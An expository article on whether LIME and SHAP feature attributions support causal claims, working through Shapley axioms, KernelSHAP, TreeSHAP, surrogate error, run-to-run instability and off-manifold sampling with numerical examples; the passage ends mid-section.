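# Can LIME and SHAP Feature Attributions Be Interpreted Causally?

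## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and what would a causal reading claim?

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. These models take a row of numbers about a person or case (its features, such as income, age or blood pressure) and return a prediction. Many accurate models consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of network weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model made a particular prediction. LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box, meaning they can query it with inputs but need not look inside. They change the input, record what happens to the output, and summarize the results as a feature attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

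Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses scores from game theory, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

"Contributed" sounds causal, and many readers take the scores as a list of causes. SHAP's own documentation warns against one version of this reading in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP with Su-In Lee. They call it tempting to assume that tools like SHAP identify what decision makers should manipulate to change outcomes. Whether a causal reading is wrong depends on which causal claim the reader has in mind, and there are at least three.

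### Three causal claims about one loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict the probability that an applicant will repay. The average prediction across all applicants is 80 per cent, but the model predicts 62 per cent for one applicant, and the bank turns her down. An explainer splits the 18-point gap among four features: late payments (−12), income (−5), savings (−4) and years at her current address (+3). She concludes that her late payments caused the refusal.

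She may mean that if a clerk retyped her row with zero late payments instead of four and left every other number alone, the model's output would rise. This is an *input-to-output claim*, a claim about how the model's output changes when its inputs change. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered row, without changing anything in the applicant's life.

She may instead mean that she would have got a better prediction had she paid her bills on time. That is a *feature-to-prediction claim*, about how the prediction changes when a feature changes in the world and other features respond. Paying on time would have spared her the penalty fees and left her with more savings, so both features would have changed. To work out the new prediction, she needs the model and some knowledge of how late payments affect savings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the place of causality in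 explainable AI, criticizes advice such as "with more education, your loan would be approved" for assuming that a person's education can change while everything it affects stays the same. *Causal SHAP* (2025) similarly criticizes SHAP for disregarding the causal relationships among a model's inputs.

Suppose the bank's managers are considering sending customers payment reminders. They want to know whether fewer late payments would make people more likely to repay their loans. This is a *feature-to-outcome claim*, a claim about how the real outcome, rather than the prediction, changes when a feature changes in the world. Late payments might help the model predict repayment only because people in unstable jobs tend to pay late. Reminders would then reduce late payments and raise the predictions without changing repayment. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal attribution score as an alternative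 to LIME and SHAP, lists several ways a feature can predict well without being a cause that anyone could act on. The feature may be a proxy for the cause, an effect of it, or a marker of who received some treatment. Conversely, an intervention can have a real effect even when the feature it acts on has little predictive importance.

An example in the original LIME paper shows how far the two claims can diverge. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The input-to-output reading is sensible, since removing sneezing from the record should lower the predicted probability of flu. The feature-to-outcome reading reverses cause and effect, because flu causes sneezing, and a patient who suppresses a sneeze still has the flu. No doctor would make this mistake, but it is much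 harder to notice when the features are late payments and savings.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the distinction by giving each feature two variables, one for the person's true feature and one for the number that goes into the algorithm. The two are ordinarily equal, but an analyst can set the second to any value. On this view, the inputs cause the output because the algorithm computes the output from them, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. The attribute that the model predicts may even be a cause of the features, as when a model predicts flu from its symptoms.

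In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. People rarely state these assumptions, and they rarely hold. The apparent conflict with Janzing and colleagues is mostly about what the intervention changes. Sarpong and Commey appear to mean a change to the feature itself, while Janzing and colleagues appear to mean a change to the number in the row.

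### Interventions and causal graphs

Stating these claims exactly takes a few terms from the theory of causation, most of which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The clerk who changes the late-payments entry from four to zero intervenes on that input.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes, such as job loss → late payments → penalty fees → lower savings.

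A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. If losing a job leads people both to pay late and to move to a cheaper home, late payments and recent moves will be correlated in the bank's data even if neither affects the other.

A *mediator* is a step on the path from one variable to another. Penalty fees mediate between late payments and savings in the graph above.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Both a high income and a clean payment record help an applicant to get a loan, so among people who got one, those with low incomes will tend to have clean records, even if income and record are unrelated among applicants at large. (A bank that trains its model only on loans it granted has selected its data in just this way.)

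Intervening on a variable and observing it can give different answers. Applicants with no late payments tend to have steadier jobs and more savings, and their average prediction reflects those differences too. Changing one applicant's late-payment entry to zero leaves her savings entry unchanged. Janzing and colleagues show the difference with three variables X1, X2 and X3 that share a hidden common cause and all influence a fourth, Y. After do(X1 = x1), Y is averaged over X2 and X3 as they are distributed in the whole population. When we instead observe cases where X1 happens to equal x1, Y is averaged over X2 and X3 as they are distributed among those cases, so part of any difference in Y is due to X2 and X3.

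### How LIME produces its scores

LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, first represents the input as pieces that a person can recognise. For a text, the pieces are words, even if the classifier uses something less readable, such as word embeddings. For an image, they are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. A vector x′ records whether each piece is present (1) or absent (0), so every piece in the input being explained has the value 1.

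1. LIME picks a number at random, keeps that many of the ones in x′, also at random, and turns the others into zeros. In a text this deletes words; in an image it greys out super-pixels. Call the altered vector z′.
2. It converts z′ back into an ordinary input z and queries the model for its prediction f(z).
3. It gives the sample a weight for closeness to the original input x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary straight-line distance for images) and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
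4. After N samples it selects at most K pieces with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty drives weak coefficients to zero, and fits a linear model on those K pieces by weighted least squares.
5. It reports the K coefficients.

The linear model g is the surrogate model. In one line, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the samples and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, here infinite as soon as g uses more than K pieces. The Lasso step is a shortcut, because solving this problem directly is intractable. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

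Each coefficient is the amount by which the surrogate's output changes when one piece goes from absent to present and the others stay fixed. So a LIME score has the form of an input-to-output claim about the surrogate, and it applies to the model only to the extent that the surrogate fits the model.

In one of the paper's experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belong to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people should trust neither the classifier nor its accuracy figure.

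That conclusion depends on both LIME's output and the reader's own knowledge. LIME could establish only the input-to-output claim, that header words change the classifier's output. The classifier looks bad because readers already know that the feature-to-outcome claim is false, since a header has no connection with a writer's religion. Few readers know whether the feature-to-outcome claim is true for the loan applicant's late payments.

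### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and a baseline prediction. The baseline can be a single input or a population of inputs. For a population, the baseline prediction is the average over its inputs.

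To use Shapley's answer, one must first specify what each partial group of players would earn. The value function v(S) does this by giving the prediction credited to the model when it has only the features in the set S. With all features present, v is the actual prediction f(x), and with none present it is the baseline. For the sets in between, most models cannot make a prediction with features missing, so SHAP fills in the missing features with values from the data and averages the resulting outputs. Whether those values should depend on the features that are present is contested, but the choice makes no difference when the features are independent of one another, as they are in the example below.

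A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to v over all orders in which the features can be added. For feature i out of M,

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that, in a random order of all M features, exactly the members of S come before i.

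A small model makes this concrete. Let

f = 2a + 3b + 4ab,

where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The four possible rows give f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 3 and f(1,1) = 9. The row to explain is (1,1).

With no features known, v is the average of the four outputs, 14/4 = 3.5. If we know only that a = 1, b is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v({a}) = (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. Similarly, v({b}) = (3 + 9)/2 = 6. With both known, v = 9. The features can be added in two orders, a then b or b then a.

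| Order | What a adds | What b adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a first, then b | 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 | 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 |
| b first, then a | 9 − 6 = 3 | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 |

The Shapley values are 2.5 for a and 3 for b. They add up to 5.5, the difference between the prediction of 9 and the average of 3.5.

Why this average and no other? Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the payoff satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey set out as follows:

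- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

The proof breaks any game into simpler games. In the example, a alone is worth 2 above the baseline, b alone is worth 2.5, and together they are worth 5.5, which is 1 more than their sum. The game is therefore the sum of three simpler ones. The first assigns 2 to any group that includes a, the second assigns 2.5 to any group that includes b, and the third assigns 1 only to the full pair. The dummy axiom and efficiency give the 2 to a and the 2.5 to b, and symmetry splits the 1 equally between them. Additivity allows these shares to be added, so a gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and b gets 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

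Lundberg and Lee state the uniqueness result with a different set of properties, better suited to explanations. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the scores to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature missing from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are.

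The axioms govern how to divide v once somebody has chosen it, but they don't restrict the choice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP finds the true importance of each feature, although people sometimes read it that way. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also question additivity, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining three axioms. One could, for example, divide the payoff equally among all features that are not dummies, which would give a and b 2.75 each. Kumar and colleagues grant that additivity makes good sense for models that are themselves sums of separate terms. They doubt it for other models, which include 2a + 3b + 4ab because its last term multiplies a and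 b.

None of the axioms mentions causes. Where causal content enters, it enters through v.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of sets S doubles with every added feature. Twenty features give 1,048,576 sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Before SHAP existed, Štrumbelj and Kononenko approximated the result for black-box models by averaging over a random sample of feature orders. Lundberg and Lee found a more efficient method based on LIME.

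Their *KernelSHAP* keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. It switches features on and off, queries the model, and fits a linear surrogate g(z′) = φ(0) + Σ φ(i) · z′(i), where z′(i) is 1 if feature i is present. There is no penalty for complexity, and each on-off pattern with k features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with this weighting and all patterns included, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. At k = 0 and k = M the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice the program treats these two patterns as fixed conditions: φ(0) must equal the baseline figure, and φ(0) plus all the scores must equal the prediction.

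In the example, the fit must satisfy φ(0) = 3.5 and φ(a) + φ(b) = 5.5. The patterns "only a" and "only b" get equal weight, so the program minimises (5.5 − 3.5 − φ(a))² + (6 − 3.5 − φ(b))² under these conditions. The minimum is at φ(a) = 2.5 and φ(b) = 3, the same values as before.

LIME gives most weight to samples that resemble the original input, whereas KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric. With ten features, a pattern with one feature present gets the same weight (0.1) as a pattern with one feature missing, and a pattern with five present gets about 0.0014. So a KernelSHAP score depends heavily on rows in which nearly all of the person's feature values have been replaced with somebody else's. The explanation is "local" in that it concerns one prediction, but it does not describe the model's behaviour in a small neighbourhood of one row.

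With many features, KernelSHAP samples patterns rather than evaluating them all, so its scores are estimates with some noise. A decision tree is a series of questions about single features that ends in a leaf with a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. For these models, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) derived *TreeSHAP*, which is faster and avoids the sampling noise by computing the value function directly from the trees. To find v(S), the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. At a question about a feature in S, it follows the branch that fits the person. If the feature is absent from S, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way.

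One of their examples is a tree that scores disease risk from cough and fever, splitting first on cough. Without a cough the risk is 0, with a cough alone it is 10, and with both symptoms it is 90. Each of the four symptom combinations has the same number of training rows, so the average risk is 25. Now take a person with both symptoms. If only the fever is known, the algorithm follows both branches of the cough split and averages 0 and 90, so v({fever}) = 45. If only the cough is known, it averages 10 and 90, so v({cough}) = 50. Averaging each symptom's contribution over both orders gives 30 points for fever and 35 for cough.

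An older method by Saabas uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. It gives cough 25 points and fever 40, although cough is the more influential feature in this tree. Lundberg, Erion and Lee built the example to show why averaging over orders matters.

A naive version of this calculation would run once for every set S. TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass by tracking what share of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. The work then grows with T · L · D² instead of T · L · 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for reasonably precise scores on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features.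 They also supply a variant of TreeSHAP that treats present and absent features as independent. Each version is exact only for its own v, so the two can disagree when features are correlated.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee also tested whether the scores match human intuition. They showed 34 online participants a simpler tree, in which risk is 80 with both cough and fever and 0 otherwise, and told them that a person's risk had gone from an expected 20 to 80. Asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, most people split them equally, as the Shapley value does. This is decent evidence that the scores match a common idea of fair credit, but it is no evidence about the effects of changes, because the participants never predicted what would happen without the cough. For someone with both symptoms, removing the cough lowers the tree's output by 80 points, from 80 to 0, although the cough's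 score is only 30.

### Why a score differs from the effect of a change

The same thing happens with 2a + 3b + 4ab. Setting a to 0 in the row (1,1) lowers the output by 6, from 9 to 3, but the Shapley value of a is 2.5. A reader who took the Shapley value as the answer to "what if a were 0?" would underestimate the drop by more than a factor of two, even though the two inputs are independent, the model has no noise and the Shapley value is exact.

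The gap comes from two rounds of averaging. First, when a is absent, the calculation draws its value from the population instead of setting it to 0, and half the time that value is 1. Adding a when b is already present therefore raises the output by only 9 − 6 = 3, half of the full effect. Second, when a is added before b, b is 0 half the time, and changing a from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 2 instead of 6. The mean of 2 and 6 is 4, and halving it again gives 2. The score is the mean of 3 and 2, which is 2.5.

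A different baseline removes the halving but keeps the averaging over b. If we compare (1,1) with the single row (0,0) instead of the whole population, v takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 9, and the scores become 4 for a and 5 for b, even though the model and the explained row are the same. Kumar and colleagues state that, for a baseline of this kind, the effect of changing one input is just one of the contributions that go into the average.

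LIME can give several values for the same function, depending on the kernel width. Suppose it queries all four rows once and uses both features. The explained row gets weight 1, each row with one feature changed gets a smaller weight w, and (0,0) gets w², as the kernel implies with straight-line distance. The coefficient of a is then 2 + 4/(1 + w). It is 4 if all rows have equal weight, and it rises towards 6, the true effect of switching a off, as the kernel narrows.

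| Calculation at (1,1) | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in output when the input goes to 0 and the other stays | 6 | 7 |
| Shapley values, population as baseline | 2.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values, the row (0,0) as baseline | 4 | 5 |
| LIME coefficients, equal weights | 4 | 5 |
| LIME coefficients, w = 1/4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The rows of the table are all correct answers to slightly different questions about the same model. Only the top row answers the question the loan applicant would ask about a retyped form.

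The interaction term 4ab is the main reason the scores don't match the effect of changing a. Without it, the model is 2a + 3b, switching off a lowers the output by 2 whatever the value of b, and LIME returns 2 at every kernel width. The Shapley value with the population as baseline is then 1. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, which multiplies a feature's weight by its difference from the average, here 2 × (1 − 0.5). That score equals the drop in the output if a moved from 1 to its average. With interactions, the scores no longer correspond to effects in this way, and tree ensembles and neural networks, the models people mostly want explained, owe much of their accuracy to interactions.

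Every number in the table is calculated from f and the distribution of its inputs, without using the true outcome or the meaning of a and b. Suppose a stands for a record without late payments, b for a high income, and f for a score that a bank uses to predict repayment. The Shapley values would be 2.5 and 3 whether paying on time makes people more likely to repay or is merely more common among people with steady jobs.

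## How much error does the surrogate model introduce?

LIME's surrogate can differ from the black-box model for three reasons. The model's output may curve or jump where the surrogate has to be linear. LIME may draw too few samples to find the best linear fit. The best fit also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which the user or the software has to set.

### The slope of x³ at zero

Take a model with a single feature, f(x) = x³, and explain its prediction at x = 0, where the curve is flat and the true slope is 0. Suppose an explainer draws values of x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, queries the model on each, and fits a straight line by least squares. Here s sets the size of the neighbourhood, as the kernel width does in LIME. With unlimited samples, the fitted slope is

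E[x · x³] / E[x²] = 3s⁴ / s² = 3s².

The slope is 3 at s = 1 and 0.03 at s = 0.1. If two users differed only in which of these values they chose, one would report a strong effect and the other almost none.

One might hope to catch the problem by checking how well the line fits. LIME returns an R² with its scores, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the line through x³ it is

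(3s⁴)² / (s² · 15s⁶) = 9/15 = 0.6,

and s cancels. Zooming in on x³ shrinks the curve without changing its shape, so a line fits it equally well at every width. An R² of 0.6 does warn both users that a line misses a good deal, but it gives them no reason to prefer one slope over the other.

The smallest width gives the best answer here only because the question was about the slope at a point. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so in a narrow enough neighbourhood every feature gets a score of zero at almost every input, even if the tree relies on it heavily. The slope at a point is also the wrong measure for someone asking about a change of a whole unit. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises x³ by 1, and neither 3 nor 0.03 matches that increase. The right width depends on the size of the change the reader has in mind, but LIME's default width depends on the number of columns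 in the table.

### LIME's defaults for tables

LIME perturbs text by deleting words, but it can't delete a number such as income from a row of data. According to the LIME documentation, the software by default splits each numerical feature into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data, and counts a feature as present when its value falls in the same quartile as the explained row's value. It draws 5,000 samples, sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse these defaults mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and conclude that the penalty makes virtually no difference with this many samples.

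To make a sample, LIME picks a quartile at random for each feature and then draws a value inside it. It picks each quartile without regard to the others, so some of the rows may be combinations that never occur in reality. The distance between a sample and the explained row depends only on how many features landed in a different quartile. If m out of d features did, the sample gets the weight

exp(−m / 1.125d).

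A sample that shares every quartile with the explained row gets weight 1, and one that shares none gets 0.41, whatever the number of features. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default width as √(0.75d), which is slightly wider than the documented value and would make the weights more even.) Samples that share every quartile are also rare: one in 256 with the loan applicant's four features, or about 20 out of 5,000, and about one in a million with ten features. So the surrogate is fitted mostly to samples that differ from her row in most features, and the kernel does little to discount them.

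Garreau and von Luxburg show that as the kernel widens, each LIME score approaches a difference between two averages. If the applicant's income is in the lowest quartile, the score for income is roughly the model's average output on samples with lowest-quartile incomes, minus its average output on samples with higher incomes. Since LIME assigns the inputs at random, this amounts to a randomised experiment on the model, and the difference is an average causal effect of one input on the output. The score therefore supports an input-to-output claim about the average over random rows, but the effect of income in the applicant's own row may be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

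This also means LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two applicants whose features fall in the same quartiles, even if the model gives them very different predictions. Two almost identical applicants can also get quite different explanations if they fall on opposite sides of a quartile boundary.

### When the scores track the slopes

A linear model is the easiest case for LIME because its slopes are the same everywhere, so a linear surrogate should recover them. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the scores for this case in a simplified version of tabular LIME, with normally distributed data and a kernel that uses ordinary distances between rows. With many samples, each score is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features the model ignores score zero.

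But the factor of proportionality differs between features. In one test, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other, unused features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME scored the first feature at about 11.4, the second at about −4.1 and the rest near zero. It identified the right two features and their signs, but made the first look almost three times as important as the second, even though their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's score was zero, but the first feature's was not.

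A relevant feature can disappear from the explanation because of the bins. The weighted samples centre on a point between the training average and the explained value, and the kernel width determines where. At some widths, this centre can fall exactly in the middle of the explained value's bin. The samples outside the bin then lie symmetrically on both sides of it. For a linear model, their average output equals the average output inside the bin, so whether the feature is in its bin seems to make no difference.

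Under the actual defaults, where the kernel counts bins, the kernel width drops out of the formula for linear models, so this failure cannot occur. But Garreau and von Luxburg found that the number of bins can cause the same problem. A feature's score is now its slope multiplied by the difference between its average value in the explained row's bin and its average value in the other bins. Suppose a feature has a slope of 1 and is spread evenly from −10 to 10, so that its four quartiles have midpoints −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5.

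| Explained value | True slope | Score with 4 bins | Score with 5 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 − 0.83 = −3.33 | 0 |

With five bins, both values fall in the middle bin, which has a midpoint of 0, and the midpoints of the other four bins also average 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran a ten-feature linear model on data of this kind, all ten scores became nearly zero when they went from four bins to five.

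In the four-bin column, the score at −1 is negative even though raising the feature always raises the output. The negative sign means that this bin yields a lower output than the other bins do on average. An applicant who read it causally, as "more of this feature would hurt me", would get the direction wrong, even though the model is linear and there is no sampling noise.

For non-linear models, the kernel width matters again even under the defaults. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth regression model on a wine dataset and found a feature whose score changed sign as they varied the width. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. This is reasonable advice for anyone who wants stable scores, but wide kernels produce them by averaging over most of the range of the data, so the scores describe the model as a whole more than its behaviour near one row.

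### How much the scores vary between runs

These formulas hold for unlimited samples. In practice, each run of LIME trains its surrogate on a different random sample, which is why repeated runs disagree, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the sampling error is as large as before and the user can no longer see it.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations disagreed between runs on a breast cancer dataset. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and ran LIME 100 times on one patient's record, with 1,000 samples per run, asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed between runs. Part of the instability comes from the Lasso, which LIME used here to select features and which tends to select irrelevant ones early.

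More recent measurements vary with the kind of data:

- For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures and compared the rankings of the top ten super-pixels. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied LIME to models that make predictions from traces, which are sequences of recorded events. LIME's stability fell as the average trace grew longer. The correlation was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree ensemble.
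- Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, with the same number of samples for both. They counted how many of the top-ranked features had scores that stayed clearly apart across runs. For random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every input in two datasets, on 96 per cent of inputs in the third and on 74 per cent in the fourth.

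The comparison by Conti and colleagues is good evidence that SHAP's rankings are more repeatable than LIME's for the same amount of computation, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate. A program that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get a perfect result. An explainer can also get a poor result even when its estimates are good, because if two features affect the model's output equally, their scores will overlap however precisely they are estimated.

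Several variants of LIME try to reduce this variation. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME sets the number of samples automatically. Each time it adds a feature to the list, it tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample. If the lead is too small to be sure, it calculates how many samples would be enough, draws them and starts again. For example, if the test requires a p-value of 0.05 and the current lead gives 0.2, the sample must grow by a factor of (1.64 / 0.84)², or about 3.8, so 1,000 samples become roughly 3,800. Zhou and colleagues recommend an upper limit on the number of samples, because no number can separate two features that are exactly tied.

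Another approach fits the surrogate to nearby rows of the training data instead of random samples. This gives the same explanation every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may approximate the model badly where training rows are scarce. Explanations would therefore be least reliable for unusual applicants, who may have the most reason to ask for them.

Narrowing the kernel makes the sampling problem worse, because fewer samples carry any real weight. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's scores come close to their limit if the number of samples is large enough, where "large enough" grows with

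d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²)

for d features and kernel width σ. For ten features the middle term alone is about a trillion, and halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the whole by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and practice is much kinder: in the experiments by Garreau and von Luxburg, 10,000 samples were enough to bring the scores close to their predicted values. But the formula does show why a user can't simply pick a tiny neighbourhood to escape the error in the x³ example.

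### SHAP's exact sum

SHAP's scores always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, but LIME's need not. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the prediction of LIME's surrogate generally differs from the model's, even at the row being explained and even when the model is linear.

In one sense, SHAP has no surrogate error, as the exact sum can suggest. KernelSHAP also fits a linear surrogate, but only to calculate Shapley values. In the earlier example, f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, the surrogate with scores of 2.5 and 3 predicts 6 when only a is present, while the value function gives 5.5. This half-point difference needs no correction because the surrogate's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

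However, the sum does not show how the model behaves near the explained row. With one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. For example, the models x³, 5x and −5x all predict 0 at x = 0, and each averages 0 over a baseline population symmetric around 0. The feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0 in all three, although at x = 0 the output is flat in the first model, rises steeply in the second and falls steeply in the third. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the baseline. Methods like SHAP depend on how the model behaves on baseline inputs that may be far away, even when the user wants to know about a small change.

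Nor does the sum reveal the error that arises when KernelSHAP samples patterns of present and absent features. The two-feature example shows what happens. Suppose the program draws ten patterns at random and gets "only a" six times and "only b" four times. It then minimises

6 · (2 − φ(a))² + 4 · (2.5 − φ(b))²

under the condition that φ(a) + φ(b) = 5.5. The result is φ(a) = 2.4 and φ(b) = 3.1 instead of 2.5 and 3. Both scores are wrong, and they still add up to 5.5 because the program forces them to.

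The scores are right on average over many such draws, which fits Sarpong and Commey's remark that KernelSHAP equals the exact Shapley values in expectation. The typical error in this example is 0.5/√n after n draws, so reducing it from about 0.05 to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many draws, 10,000 instead of 100.

The rows KernelSHAP uses to fill in absent features are another source of error. If these background rows are a small sample from the population, their peculiarities affect every v(S), and repeated runs with the same rows won't reveal the error. Conti and colleagues found that SHAP's scores were almost identical between runs on two of their datasets. Those runs shared a background dataset, so the result is little evidence of how the scores would change with a different one.

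For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP removes the error from sampling patterns, so two runs on the same model give the same scores. Exact calculation does not show whether TreeSHAP's value function is the one the reader needs.

### What more computation fixes

The x³ example also separates the errors when the sample is finite. With s = 1 and 5,000 samples, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.09, so most runs give a slope between 2.8 and 3.2. With 500,000 samples, the standard error drops to about 0.009 and nearly every run gives a slope very close to 3, although the slope of x³ at zero is 0. A user who judged the explanation by its repeatability would trust it more as the sample size increased.

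| Source of error | Effect of drawing more samples | What else can reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n | Exact algorithms, for tree models |
| Linear form of LIME's surrogate | None | A more flexible surrogate |
| Choice of neighbourhood or baseline | None | A choice that matches the reader's question |

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared linear and tree-shaped surrogates on tabular datasets. It describes a trade-off in which linear surrogates give very stable but oversimplified explanations, while more flexible surrogates follow the model more closely but their explanations may vary from run to run. Drawing more samples can remove some of that variation.

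Computation cannot determine the right neighbourhood, but running the explainer at several widths shows how much the choice matters. This would have revealed the problem in the x³ example, where the slope falls from 3 to 0.03 while R² stays at 0.6. If a score keeps its sign and rough size across the range of changes that interest the reader, a claim about how input changes of that size affect the model's output becomes much more credible.

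## What goes wrong when the altered inputs could not occur?

A score can be stable from run to run and still depend on inputs that no real case could produce. To estimate v(S), KernelSHAP keeps the explained row's values for the features in S and takes all other values from a row of background data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains that KernelSHAP does this for every pairing of a background row with a sampled set S, so 100 background rows and 1,000 sets require at least 100,000 queries. Even though the explained row and the background rows are all real, combining their values can produce rows that could not occur.

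Splicing together coordinates from two points on a circle can give a point that is not on the circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, the explained point is (1, 0), and the background point is (0, 1). Keeping the explained point's first coordinate and taking the second from the background point gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Keeping only its second coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) plots KernelSHAP's queries for similar ring-shaped data, and the spliced points lie off the ring.

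The circle is the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie, and the spliced points are off-manifold. In a table, such points can be absurd. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) lists a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a person who graduated before being born, and a house whose coordinates put it in a body of water. LIME's default sampling for tables can produce such points too, because it draws each feature separately.

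### A feature that other features determine

Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which nearly every altered row is impossible. Two features, X1 and X2, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the third is their product, X3 = X1 · X2. Analysts often add columns computed from other columns, such as a ratio of debt to income. To find v({1, 2}), the explainer keeps x1 and x2 and takes X3 from another row. If the explained row is (2, 1.5, 3) and the background row is (0.5, −1, −0.5), the model makes a prediction for (2, 1.5, −0.5), which cannot occur because 2 × 1.5 is 3.

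Keeping only x1 gives (2, −1, −0.5), which is also impossible. Of the eight possible sets S, only the empty set and the full set lead to real rows. These two determine the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided among the three features depends entirely on predictions for rows that cannot exist.

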